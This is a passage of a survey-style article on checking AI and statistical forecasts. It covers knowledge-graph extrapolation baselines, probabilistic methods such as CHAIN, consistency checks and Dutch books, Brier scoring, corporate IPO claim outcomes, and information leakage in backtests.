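Predicting that past facts will recur is still a strong method. Gastinger and colleagues built a baseline that scores each answer mainly by how often and how recently the same fact held before. It needs no training beyond choosing two settings for each relation, and it beat all the published methods they compared it with on GDELT and YAGO.

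*Multi-Scale Selective State-Space Memory for Temporal Knowledge Graph Extrapolation* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes MS3M, a learned method with one component for repetition and another for everything else. MS3M reads the subject's 32 most recent events, both one by one and averaged in groups of two, four and eight. A neural network learns which of them to remember and gives every entity in the graph a score. The repetition component considers only entities that have appeared with the same subject and relation before, and favours frequent and recent ones. A learned weight blends the two results.

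One test question was who China would next express an intent to cooperate with. The general component ranked Japan, the right answer, 37th. But China had already done this with Japan 26 times, most recently the day before, and the blend moved Japan to first. The blend did worse than the general component when Guinea engaged in diplomatic cooperation with France for the first time in the data. The general component ranked France first, and the blend moved it down to fifth, behind four of Guinea's past partners.

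The table gives MRR multiplied by 100. The MS3M scores are from Xu and colleagues and the other columns from Gastinger and colleagues.

| Test set | Test facts that had occurred before | Repetition baseline | TLogic | MS3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 52.4% | 37.2 | 42.5 | 47.8 |
| ICEWS18 | 50.4% | 28.7 | 29.6 | 35.8 |
| GDELT | 64.9% | 24.5 | 19.8 | 24.3 |
| WIKI | 87.0% | 81.5 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
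| YAGO | 92.7% | 90.9 | 76.5 | 89.8 |

MS3M is clearly better than repetition on the two ICEWS sets, but on GDELT the learned methods had only matched repetition after two more years of research. CognTKE, a method from 2025, scored 24.1 there. Xu and colleagues leave the repetition baseline out of their comparison, so their paper alone does not show this. The WIKI and YAGO rows are less certain, because the two papers give very different YAGO scores, 82.2 and 65.7, for the same older method.

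*Evolving Beyond Snapshots* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 41.2 on GDELT and 51.3 on ICEWS14, far above all of these results. Two members of that team also worked on MS3M, and the later MS3M paper cites this work but omits its scores. The difference might come from how the papers treat questions with several right answers. Xu and colleagues remove only the other answers that were right at the same time, whereas Li and colleagues say they use "standard" filtering, which can mean removing answers that were right at any time and would make the test much easier. Until somebody runs both methods under the same rules, the 41.2 is weak evidence of progress.

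Xu and colleagues also split the ICEWS14 questions by how familiar the right answer was. When it appeared among the subject's recent events, MS3M's MRR was 0.758. When it had occurred with the same subject and relation, but not recently, the MRR fell to 0.382. For the remaining 38% of questions, the MRR was 0.144, about what a program would score if it always ranked the right answer seventh. The three older methods in that comparison scored 0.109 or lower on these questions.

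### Methods that return probabilities

A ranking can't be compared directly with a model's claim that something is 80% likely. Some methods therefore produce a probability.

#### Counting moves with a Markov chain

In *Integrating Activity Predictions in Knowledge Graphs*, Sculley, Stockton and Hare (2025) store the daily position of an imaginary fishing vessel in a graph. The vessel is at one of three locations on each of 100 days. A query pairs each day's location with the next day's, and the program counts the pairs. In 32 pairs the vessel starts at location 1, and in 9 of those it is at location 2 the next day, so the estimated probability of that move is $9/32\approx0.28$. The resulting model is a *Markov chain*, in which the next state depends only on the present one.

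Multiplying the table of probabilities by itself gives forecasts for later days. By the fifth day, the forecast is 33%, 36% and 30% for the three locations wherever the vessel started, so it reflects only the vessel's long-run movement patterns.

The result also depends on how much history the model includes. From location 1, the vessel has a 34% chance of being at location 3 the next day. If the model also takes into account that the vessel came from location 2, the chance is only 10%, based on one move out of ten. Sculley and colleagues generated the positions at random, so that difference is almost certainly noise. A checker that reported the 10% figure from the vessel's own record would therefore be giving users a precise-looking number with very little meaning.

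Sculley and colleagues argue that such a number describes only the past. It follows from the record that the vessel moved from location 1 to location 2 on 9 of 32 occasions. A prediction also requires the assumption that the vessel will go on behaving as it has. That assumption does not follow from the record, much as the 2024 text of the AI Act did not imply that nobody would amend it.

#### Adding up causes with CHAIN

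*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts answers to yes-or-no questions of the kind people bet on in prediction markets. Its record is a *hypergraph*, in which one link can join more than two entities. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, builds the hypergraph by extracting facts and causal links from text. Each causal link has a type (causes, enables or prevents) and a strength between 0 and 1.

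For each question, CHAIN looks for chains of causal links that end at the outcome. It multiplies the strengths of the links in each chain and gives less weight to old facts, especially those far from the outcome. A fact at the edge of the search range keeps about a tenth of its weight after 100 days, before any bonus for appearing in several records. CHAIN then sorts the chains into those for and against the outcome, drops chains that largely overlap with a stronger one, and combines the chains on each side using noisy-OR.

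Dropping the overlaps can change the probability substantially. Suppose one chain supports the outcome with a strength of 0.4 and there is nothing against it. CHAIN's formula gives a probability of 70%. If the same chain were counted twice, noisy-OR would give a combined strength of $1-0.6^2=0.64$, and the probability would rise to 82% with no new evidence.

Finally, CHAIN blends this estimate with a forecast from a language model given the same hypergraph. The graph estimate's weight grows with the number, strength and balance of the chains. If there are no chains, CHAIN uses only the language model's forecast.

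Liu and colleagues measure accuracy and *calibration*, which is how well the stated probabilities match what happens. To calculate calibration error, they group forecasts with similar probabilities, compare each group's average probability with the share of events that occurred, and average the differences. On four sets of questions, CHAIN raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 63.1% to 75.6% and lowered its calibration error from 16.3 to 10.5 percentage points. CHAIN also had the best average accuracy and calibration with the other two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gain was smaller on four further sets meant to test CHAIN on unfamiliar kinds of questions, where accuracy with GPT-4o-mini rose from 59.0% to about 65%.

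All the accuracies are multiples of 1/128, so each set probably had 128 questions, and some of the leads amount to only two questions. The three language models are old, and a current one might gain less. Still, the averages suggest that structured evidence improves a forecast. They don't show how good the graph's estimate is alone, since Liu and colleagues score the blend. Giving the graph too large a fixed share of the blend made the results worse.

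### Using the forecast as a verdict

A checker could turn any of these scores into a verdict. It might return "supported" when a model's prediction matches the graph's top answer, or when the graph gives it a probability above 50%, and "refuted" otherwise.

A language model can tell a convincing story about why a fishing vessel will go to location 2 tomorrow, and the count of 9 in 32 is a useful check on that story. With a rule-based method, a supervisor can also look up the events behind the score, such as the telephone call of 22 July. Forecasts from language models can't be traced to the same degree, even when the model works from a graph. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Self-Exploring Language Models for Explainable Link Forecasting on Temporal Graphs* that a model can reach the right prediction through flawed reasoning.

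But the checker would be comparing one forecast with another. For example, claim (b) is that Apple's operating expenses will exceed $70 billion in fiscal 2027, and a simple forecaster might predict that expenses will stay at the latest year's level. If the record ends with fiscal 2025, when expenses were $62.2 billion, the checker returns "refuted". Once the record includes about $75 billion for fiscal 2026, the verdict changes to "supported", before Apple has published any accounts for fiscal 2027.

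The error rates are also much too high to support a verdict. MS3M's first choice was right for 39% of the ICEWS14 questions, so a checker that accepted only that choice would refute 61% of the answers from a language model that got every question right. Accepting anything in the top ten would pass 64% of the right answers, but also nine or ten wrong ones for each question. A highly ranked fact may not even make sense. *Beyond Known Facts*, which uses TLogic to generate future facts for test data, has to filter out possible results such as the programmer Linus Torvalds being the doctoral adviser of the city of Taipei.

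The checker would be least reliable on the predictions people most want checked, such as a new chief executive or a first agreement between two countries, because the record has no earlier case to count. In November 2025, such a checker would have refuted a correct prediction that John Ternus would succeed Tim Cook at Apple. Few people need help predicting repeated events, such as China again talking of cooperating with Japan.

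#### When the two forecasts agree

Agreement is reassuring only if the forecasts have different sources. Suppose two forecasters are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and both say yes, the probability of yes is

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}\approx 0.84.$$

If the second forecaster copies the first, the figure stays at 70%. A language model and an event graph have partly overlapping information, because both learn from the news. The overlap is greater in CHAIN because one language model builds the hypergraph and another reads it before making its own forecast. To get a second opinion, a checker would have to use CHAIN's causal estimate from before the blending step.

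Researchers can remove some of the overlap. Ding and colleagues replace all names in the graph with numbers, so that their language model can't use memorized events and has to rely on the pattern of links. Wang (2026), in *Temporal Evidence-Parameter Co-Alignment for LLM Reasoning over Temporal Knowledge Graphs*, instead turns past events into sentences, which lets the language model use the meaning of the names but also whatever it has memorized about them.

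#### When they disagree

When forecasts disagree, at least one is badly off, but the disagreement doesn't show which. This justifies a closer look at the prediction. To help, a checker can keep its verdict on (b) as "insufficient" and separately list Apple's expenses for the last three years as evidence. A supervisor can then ask the model why this case would differ from the past.

A good reason for disagreeing with the graph will often be a fact that the graph lacks, such as a news report that Cook plans to retire. In that case, the graph needs updating and the prediction can stand. If the model has no such reason, it should lower its confidence or withdraw the prediction. How much it should adjust depends on the number of past cases. A model that is 95% sure of a move the vessel made on 9 of 32 occasions should explain why, but one that departs from a single move out of ten need not. If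 the event has never happened before, we should expect a low score from the graph whether or not the prediction is right, so the disagreement is hardly a reason to change the prediction.

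## Testing predictions for consistency before the outcome

A supervisor can compare a model's prediction with a graph's forecast, but can also compare the model's own forecasts with each other. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that Apple's operating expenses will exceed $70 billion in fiscal 2027 and, when asked separately, a 65% chance that they will exceed $80 billion. If Apple spends more than $80 billion, it also spends more than $70 billion, so exceeding $80 billion can't be more likely than exceeding $70 billion. At least one of the forecasts is wrong, and the supervisor can tell this before Apple publishes its accounts.

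Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their program takes a question, writes logically related ones, asks the forecaster each one separately, and tests whether the answers obey the laws of probability.

### Four of the ten conditions

In the table, P is claim (b), the $70 billion prediction, and Q is the claim that Apple's operating income will fall in fiscal 2027. $F(P)$ is the probability the forecaster gives P, and $F(Q\mid P)$ is the probability it gives Q assuming P is true.

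| Check | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $F(P)+F(\text{not }P)=1$ | 0.6 for P requires 0.4 for "$70 billion or less" |
| Consequence | $F(P)\le F(R)$ if P implies R | 0.6 for P requires at least 0.6 for "more than $60 billion" |
| Conditional | $F(P)\,F(Q\mid P)=F(P\text{ and }Q)$ | 0.6 for P, and 0.5 for Q if P happens, require 0.3 for both |
| Expected evidence | $F(P)=F(P\mid Q)F(Q)+F(P\mid\text{not }Q)(1-F(Q))$ | $0.6=0.75\times0.4+0.5\times0.6$ |

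Under the expected-evidence condition, if news of falling income would raise the forecast for P, news of steady or rising income must lower it, and the two revised forecasts must average out to today's forecast. The other six checks cover rewordings of one question, questions combined with "and" or "or", and a longer chain of conditions.

### The arbitrage measure

Forecasters seldom give the same number twice, so a consistency check must distinguish small slips from serious contradictions. One way is to treat each probability as the price the forecaster would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to P and 0.6 to not-P would pay $1.10 for the two tickets. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the seller gains 10 cents whatever happens.

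Such a guaranteed profit is called a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when no single probability distribution fits all the forecasts. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the theorem holds in both directions, so a set of forecasts that allows no Dutch book will pass any other consistency test of the same numbers.

Paleka and colleagues measure the profit with a different kind of bet. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p$ to $p'$ gains $\log(p'/p)$ if the event happens and $\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$ if it doesn't. The size of a violation, $V$, is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

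With forecasts of 0.5 for P and 0.6 for not-P, the trader replaces them with consistent prices $r$ and $1-r$. The total profit is $\log\frac{r^2}{0.5\times0.4}$ if P happens and $\log\frac{(1-r)^2}{0.5\times0.6}$ if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is largest when these are equal, at $r\approx0.45$, which gives

$$V=-2\log\left(\sqrt{0.5\times0.4}+\sqrt{0.5\times0.6}\right)\approx0.01.$$

A set of forecasts fails the check if it reaches the paper's threshold, which corresponds to giving the Republicans and Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election.

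The sum of forecasts of 0.89 for P and 0.01 for not-P is also 0.1 away from 1, but their violation is about 0.057. That seems right, because the first forecast implies an 11% chance of not-P and the second gives it 1%, which could lead to very different decisions.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. The outcomes were already known, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A positive correlation in the table means forecasters with smaller violations tended to be more accurate.

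| Check (arbitrage measure) | Site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 is the only correlation above 0.9 among 40 (ten checks, two sets of questions and two ways of measuring violations), so it may be partly luck. Stronger models also tend to do better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined checks. The paper's other measure of violations, which is how many standard deviations the forecasts are from consistent ones, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. I would therefore treat consistency as modest evidence of accuracy and the conditional check as the most promising check.

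Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini by patching its answers. Their program asks the model a question and a related one, finds the trader's consistent prices, and returns the new price as its forecast. In the example above, it would replace 0.5 with 0.45. The patched forecaster became more consistent on the checks they patched it for, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. They patched only for negation, rewording and expected evidence, which had little to do with accuracy on the news questions. The experiment doesn't show whether patching for the conditional check would have worked better.

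### Results from newer models

All eight models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges. The logical relations between ranges are known exactly, so a program could search for the best Dutch book across all the answers at once. In one case, the probabilities for two neighbouring ranges were 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but the probability for the combined range was 0.8167.

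The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, but the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have covered the test period, which could have improved their accuracy scores and makes the correlation less certain.

How a checker asks its questions matters as much as the choice of model. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt, its violations almost disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports a similar effect with questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test. In separate chats, the models broke the laws of probability in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and condition. Within a single dialogue, Gemini 2.5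 Pro did so in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one of 30.

A model that can see its first answer can work out the second by subtraction. A checker should therefore ask each question in a new session, or it will mostly be testing arithmetic. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on mutually exclusive outcomes, but high scores like these are hard to interpret without knowing whether the models answered the questions together.

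Separate sessions can also show how easily a forecast changes. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when they added the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". They also asked it about returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, and the guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar. A supervisor can run this test today on a prediction about 2035, years before the prediction's accuracy is known.

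### Consistency as a training signal

Training a model to forecast accurately can make it more consistent as a side effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model, OpenForecaster-8B, that learned from the outcomes of past questions. On Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028, its arbitrage violations fell 15% overall after training. They fell 75% on the "and" check but rose on the negation check.

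*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained directly for consistency. GPT-5.1 searches the web and answers a question together with about six related ones. A smaller model then reads all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revises each forecast. Its training penalises errors, logical violations and large departures from the original forecasts roughly equally. The table compares the full method with versions missing a component, and with a purely mathematical correction that moves the forecasts to the nearest consistent numbers.

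| Method | Brier score | Violations where probabilities must sum to 1 | Violations where one event implies another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Repeated runs of one question, no related ones | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |

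The consistency penalty made the forecasts more consistent but no more accurate. Removing the related questions hardly changed accuracy either. Most of the gain depended on the model reading the reasoning and learning from outcomes.

The last row helps explain why patching had so little effect in the 2024 experiment. Yuan and colleagues describe a forecaster that gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent pair is 0.45 and 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the correction makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

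Dragonevskiy (2026) shows in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that such a correction reduces the total squared error across the related questions, whatever the outcome. But the reduction can be tiny. In this example, the total error falls only from 0.410 to 0.405 if the candidate loses.

### Taking the logical relations from a record

In most of these experiments, a language model wrote the related questions. This works well when the model writes a new question to fit a given relation. After another model had approved such questions, Yuan and colleagues checked 150 groups of them by hand and found no mistakes.

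Finding relations between questions that already exist is much harder. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) used a language model to look for logical links between markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Only 13 of the 374 pairs checked were valid. A record could supply some of these relations more reliably, because people have already entered them for other purposes.

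**Subclass.** An *ontology* records categories and how they are related, such as that statins are a kind of cholesterol-lowering drug. Given that relation, a forecaster can't consistently give a higher probability to "regulators will approve a new statin by 2030" than to "regulators will approve a new cholesterol-lowering drug by 2030". *OA-RAG* (2026) gives a language model a tool for querying an ontology. The tool follows chains of categories automatically and returns "entailed", "not entailed" or "unknown name". A checker could use it to find questions that should constrain each other.

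**Part-of.** Hokkaido is part of Japan, so a major earthquake in Hokkaido by 2030 can't be more likely than one in Japan. But a fall in Hokkaido's population doesn't imply a fall in Japan's, so the checker needs a rule about which events carry over from a part to the whole.

**Mutually exclusive outcomes.** If a company has only one chief executive at a time, the probabilities that different people will hold the job on a given date can't add up to more than 1. Ontologies can also mark two classes as *disjoint*, meaning nothing belongs to both. *Benchmarking Automated Knowledge Graph Construction from Semi-Structured Data* (2026) uses such relations to find incompatible statements in a graph.

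Polymarket's database groups the possible outcomes of an event and allows exactly one to come true, so the prices of those outcomes should add up to $1. Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders earned $40 million in a year from prices that broke this rule or conflicted across markets. But the rule can be wrong. At the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, the organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, while the database allowed only one. A forecaster who expected a shared title, and let the players' probabilities add up to more than 1, would have failed the check despite being right.

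**Accounting rules.** Apple's operating expenses are the sum of its research expenses and its selling and administrative expenses, so claim (b) must be true if the first exceeds $45 billion and the second exceeds $27 billion. Suppose a model gives these conditions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The probability that both hold is at least $0.9+0.8-1=0.7$, so the model must also give (b) at least 0.7. If it gives (b) only 0.6, the three probabilities are inconsistent.

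The record contains no figures for fiscal 2027, but checking the forecasts against it still reveals a mistake. The check doesn't show which of the three is wrong, so the checker shouldn't mark (b) as "refuted". The checker should report that the forecasts are inconsistent and list all three, along with the rule that links them.

BeliefBank, a 2021 system, does something similar for ordinary facts. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) explains that people supply implications between statements, and a solver changes the answers that clash with the others. Applying this to forecasts requires probabilities instead of true and false, and relations that will still hold on the date being forecast. Hokkaido will almost certainly still be part of Japan in 2030, but Apple could have two chief executives at the same time by then.

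### Consistent forecasts from a forecaster that knows nothing

A forecaster that gives 0.5 to every question passes the negation check, because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1. It also passes six of the other nine checks. It fails the conditional check, because $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ but it gives 0.5 to both events happening together. But a forecaster that treated unrelated events as independent coin tosses would give 0.25 and pass, despite having no more information about the world.

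A model trained only for consistency can stop distinguishing true statements from false ones. This happened in two of four runs when Dragonevskiy penalised a small Qwen model for every profit a bettor could guarantee against its answers to true-or-false questions. The model either gave 0.5 to everything or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. In a second experiment, he also penalised wrong answers to questions with known answers, and eight of ten runs remained stable. For predictions, the known answers would have to come from questions that have already been settled.

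Confident forecasts can be just as consistent and much more misleading. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Similarly, a model that gave claim (b) a probability of 0.02 and "$70 billion or less" a probability of 0.98 would pass the negation check, even though Apple's expenses had probably reached $75 billion the year before.

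## Scoring predictions once the outcome is known

Once Apple files its accounts for fiscal 2027, in autumn 2027, a checker can use them to find out whether claim (b) came true, which a consistency check can't show. Testing (b) will then be as easy as testing claim (a), provided that somebody kept the prediction and worded it so that the accounts can settle it.

### Wording a prediction so that a filing can settle it

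Forecasting tournaments rank people by results, so their organisers have had to work out how to word questions. Metaculus, which runs such tournaments, publishes *resolution criteria* with each question to state in advance how the outcome will decide the answer. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives examples from the spring 2026 tournament. One question asked for the average American petrol price in April, and Metaculus resolved it at $4.103 a gallon using figures from the US Energy Information Administration. Another asked whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March.

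A prediction needs exact wording, a deadline, a named source that will decide it, and a stored probability with the date on which the forecaster gave it. Claim (b), "They will exceed $70 billion in fiscal 2027", has an amount and a year but lacks the rest. It could become:

> Apple's total operating expenses for fiscal 2027, the year ending 25 September 2027, will be more than $70 billion. The answer will be taken from the line "Total operating expenses" in the first annual report (Form 10-K) that Apple files for that year. If Apple files no such report by 31 March 2028, or the report has no such line, the question is void. The probability as of 5 December 2026 is 0.9.

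The question says "first" in case Apple later corrects the figure. The date beside the probability matters because the question gets easier with time. By August 2027 Apple will have published results for three of the year's four quarters, so a forecast of 0.99 then takes less skill than a forecast of 0.9 made the previous December. Scores are comparable only between forecasts made on about the same day.

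Exact criteria can still miss what people meant. If Apple moved some research costs to another part of its accounts, the research line could fall below $70 billion with no change in spending, and the prediction would resolve as false. Experienced question writers also get the wording wrong. Metaculus threw out 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament, at least one because an ambiguity prevented a clear answer.

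Sometimes no source records the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecasting system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7%, and its explanation included the fact that the country has no routine count of colds across the population. A human expert said that her own answer, between 5% and 10%, depended on how one read the question. People may therefore be unable to score this prediction in 2040, even though it has a probability and a deadline.

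### The Brier score

When the accounts come out, the checker can mark (b) as true or false. The probability of 0.9 needs a score. The usual choice is the Brier score, which the consistency experiments also used. If $p_i$ is the probability in forecast $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score for $n$ forecasts is

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2 .$$

Lower scores are better. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) point out in *AIA Forecaster*, their report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, that anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time. The forecast of 0.9 for (b) would score 0.01 if Apple's expenses exceed $70 billion and 0.81 if they don't.

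Metaculus asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. Its professional forecasters gave this a 78% chance, and the competing AI bots gave it 20%. Musk did not attend, so the professionals scored $0.78^2\approx0.61$ and the bots scored $0.20^2=0.04$.

The miss doesn't show that the professionals' forecast of 78% was a mistake. A forecaster who says 70% expects the event not to happen in three out of ten such cases, so one miss is compatible with the forecast. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. The outcome here does favour the bots by about 3.6 to 1, because they had given it a probability of 0.80 and the professionals had given it 0.22, but that is weak evidence when it comes from one question.

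Scoring more predictions gives stronger evidence about whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 20 independent events and those probabilities are correct, about 14 will happen. Ten or fewer would happen only about 5% of the time, and nine or fewer less than 2% of the time. Independence is hard to achieve, though. For example, 20 predictions about Apple's spending in the same year would mostly succeed or fail together.

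The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. With $q=0.7$, a forecaster who says 0.7 can expect 0.21 and one who rounds up to certainty can expect 0.30. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. The second term, $q(1-q)$, depends only on the question. A perfect forecaster would still score 0.21 on events with a 70% chance, so a Brier score means little until one knows how hard the questions were.

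Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being informative. In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no. A program that answered 33% to every one of them would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.22, but its answers would not have helped anyone tell which questions would resolve as yes.

Language models tend to give probabilities that are too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues found that their models often gave about 60% to events that deserved 85%. They corrected this by multiplying the log odds by $\sqrt3$, which turns 0.60 into 0.67 and 0.85 into 0.95. On one set of questions, this lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The correction worsens the score of any forecast on the wrong side of 50%.

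### What companies said they would do

A company going public publishes a long filing about its business and plans. Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, collected such plans and looked up their outcomes to build a test set called Vision Follow-Through.

Three annotators read each of 50 filings from 2011 to 2025 and marked the forward-looking claims. Kannan and colleagues kept the 5,066 passages that at least two annotators had marked. Annotators then sorted 1,000 of these passages into tiers by how later evidence could settle the claim.

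| Tier | What it means | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly verifiable | Names a measurable or observable outcome | Launching a named product in a named country by a set quarter | 28.2% |
| Indirectly verifiable | States an intention that later evidence bears on, with no precise benchmark | "We aim to expand into international markets" | 57.1% |
| Aspirational | States a mission or value with no clear test | "We strive to revolutionize sustainable living" | 14.7% |

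Unlike the claim filters described earlier, these tiers separate a dated prediction from a matter of taste. Claim (b) can be verified directly, but only once the outcome is known.

The annotators then read later filings, mostly annual reports, and recorded an outcome for each claim.

| Outcome | Rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | Evidence shows that the company did what it claimed, within any deadline | 36.9% |
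| Partially delivered | Evidence shows some of it | 29.6% |
| Not delivered | Enough evidence shows that it did not happen by the deadline or the date of the check | 3.1% |
| Reversed | Evidence shows that the company abandoned or contradicted the claim | 0.7% |
| Indeterminate | The evidence is too thin, the period is still running, or nobody could assess the claim | 29.7% |

A missing mention in the filings never counts as failure. Nor can an annotator choose "not delivered" before a deadline has passed.

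Almost a third of the claims (297) remained indeterminate. Only 147 claims were aspirational, such as vague mission statements, so at least 150 claims that had looked verifiable still got no verdict. Some will get one when their period ends, but others will stay unsettled however long we wait. If a company that aimed "to expand into international markets" opened one small office in Toronto, one reader would call that delivered and another would call it partial delivery. Later annual reports would add facts about the office without establishing how much expansion the company had promised.

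Vague claims are also less likely to be marked as failures, because a company has to say something definite before anyone can show that it didn't happen. Only 38 of the 1,000 claims ended as "not delivered" or "reversed", though companies may well keep most of their promises. The later filings also come from the companies themselves, which have little reason to dwell on abandoned plans. Kannan and colleagues chose filings that included a letter from the founder or chief executive. Such letters are full of aspirations, so the percentages describe these claims and not companies in general.

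The same problem affects any summary score. The software that accompanies the test set gives 1 point for delivery, half a point for partial delivery, nothing for non-delivery and minus half a point for a reversal, and it leaves out indeterminate claims. It also gives less weight to claims in vaguer tiers. Without those weights, the 1,000 claims would average 0.73, although the annotators found only 37% of them fully delivered. A model scored this way could raise its average by making its riskiest predictions too vague to settle. The software reports how many claims it left out, and a supervisor would need to see that number with the score.

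#### Models as judges of the outcome

Kannan and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the annotators' work. Each model received a claim with up to eight passages from later filings and the web, and chose one of the five outcomes. The eight models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 18.1% of claims (Llama 3.1 8B) to 44.1% (Gemma 4 31B). Always answering "delivered" would have matched the annotators on 36.9%, more than two of the models did.

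The models erred in different directions. The annotators judged 36.9% of the claims delivered, while Gemma judged 50.7% delivered and GPT-6 Luna 20.8%. Most of the models seldom chose "partially delivered", the outcome that requires comparing what happened with everything the company had promised.

These results are weak evidence about the best current models, because all eight models tested are small, old or ran without extended reasoning. Accuracy over all 1,000 claims counts a missing or malformed answer as an error. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, returned a valid judgment on 67% of the claims and was right on 52.4% of those. The models were given only what the search found, which may not have included the passage that persuaded the annotators. The software confirmed that every quotation came from the passage the model cited, but not that the quotation supported the verdict.

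A checker that stores predictions for later must first find them. When ten models marked the claims in the full filings, fewer than 18% of the passages each model marked matched a claim from the annotators. This is partly because the instructions allowed kinds of statements that the annotators had left out. Even so, a checker that stored everything these models marked would later mostly check passages that people did not consider predictions.

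Other datasets also cover corporate promises, but not their outcomes. Kannan and colleagues compare their dataset with ML-Promise, a multilingual dataset that Seki and colleagues published in 2025. ML-Promise contains promises from companies' environmental, social and governance reports, labelled by human annotators. It has no evidence of what the companies did afterwards, so a model can do well on this kind of "promise verification" without establishing whether any company kept its promise.

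### Testing forecasters on the past

Resolving (b) takes most of a year, which is too long for a developer who wants to compare two forecasting systems this week. Researchers therefore use *backtesting*, in which they ask the system to answer questions with known outcomes as if answering on an earlier date. This works only if the system has no information from after that date.

One way the outcome can leak into a test is through the model's training data. A model trained on text about the 2024 American election can't be tested fairly on who would win it. Researchers can ask only about events after the end of the model's training data, but the next model's training data will cover those events too, so a fixed set of questions won't remain a fair test.

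Search results are harder to control. Alur and colleagues give the example of a backtest set in July 2024 on whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. A harmless query such as "Google stock price analysis" may return an article that gives the answer, even if the search tool has instructions to exclude later articles. Publishers update pages, and search tools often can't detect when a page was changed.

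*Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's searches turn up information from after a question's cut-off date. A language model, Kimi-K2.5, researched questions that the forecasting site Manifold had already resolved, and the researchers examined 200 of its attempts. In 181 of them, at least one search result was dated on or after the cut-off, and only 14 attempts were free of leaks. The researchers then blocked every page with a later date or no date. In the 200 attempts they examined under this rule, no search result was dated on or after the cut-off, but 23 attempts still contained descriptions of later events. Accuracy fell by roughly 5% to 25%, depending on the type of question. Some of that fall may have come from losing useful older pages that had no date, but much of the original accuracy had probably come from looking up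 the answer.

Alur and colleagues estimate a much lower rate for their own system, with leaks in about 1.65% of search results. They had a language model flag suspicious results and checked 502 flagged and unflagged results by hand. The model had missed nine of the 25 real leaks in that sample. Removing all flagged results changed the system's Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. Neither test removes the leaks that the model missed, but those would have to matter far more than the flagged ones to explain the system's accuracy, so the result is fairly reassuring.

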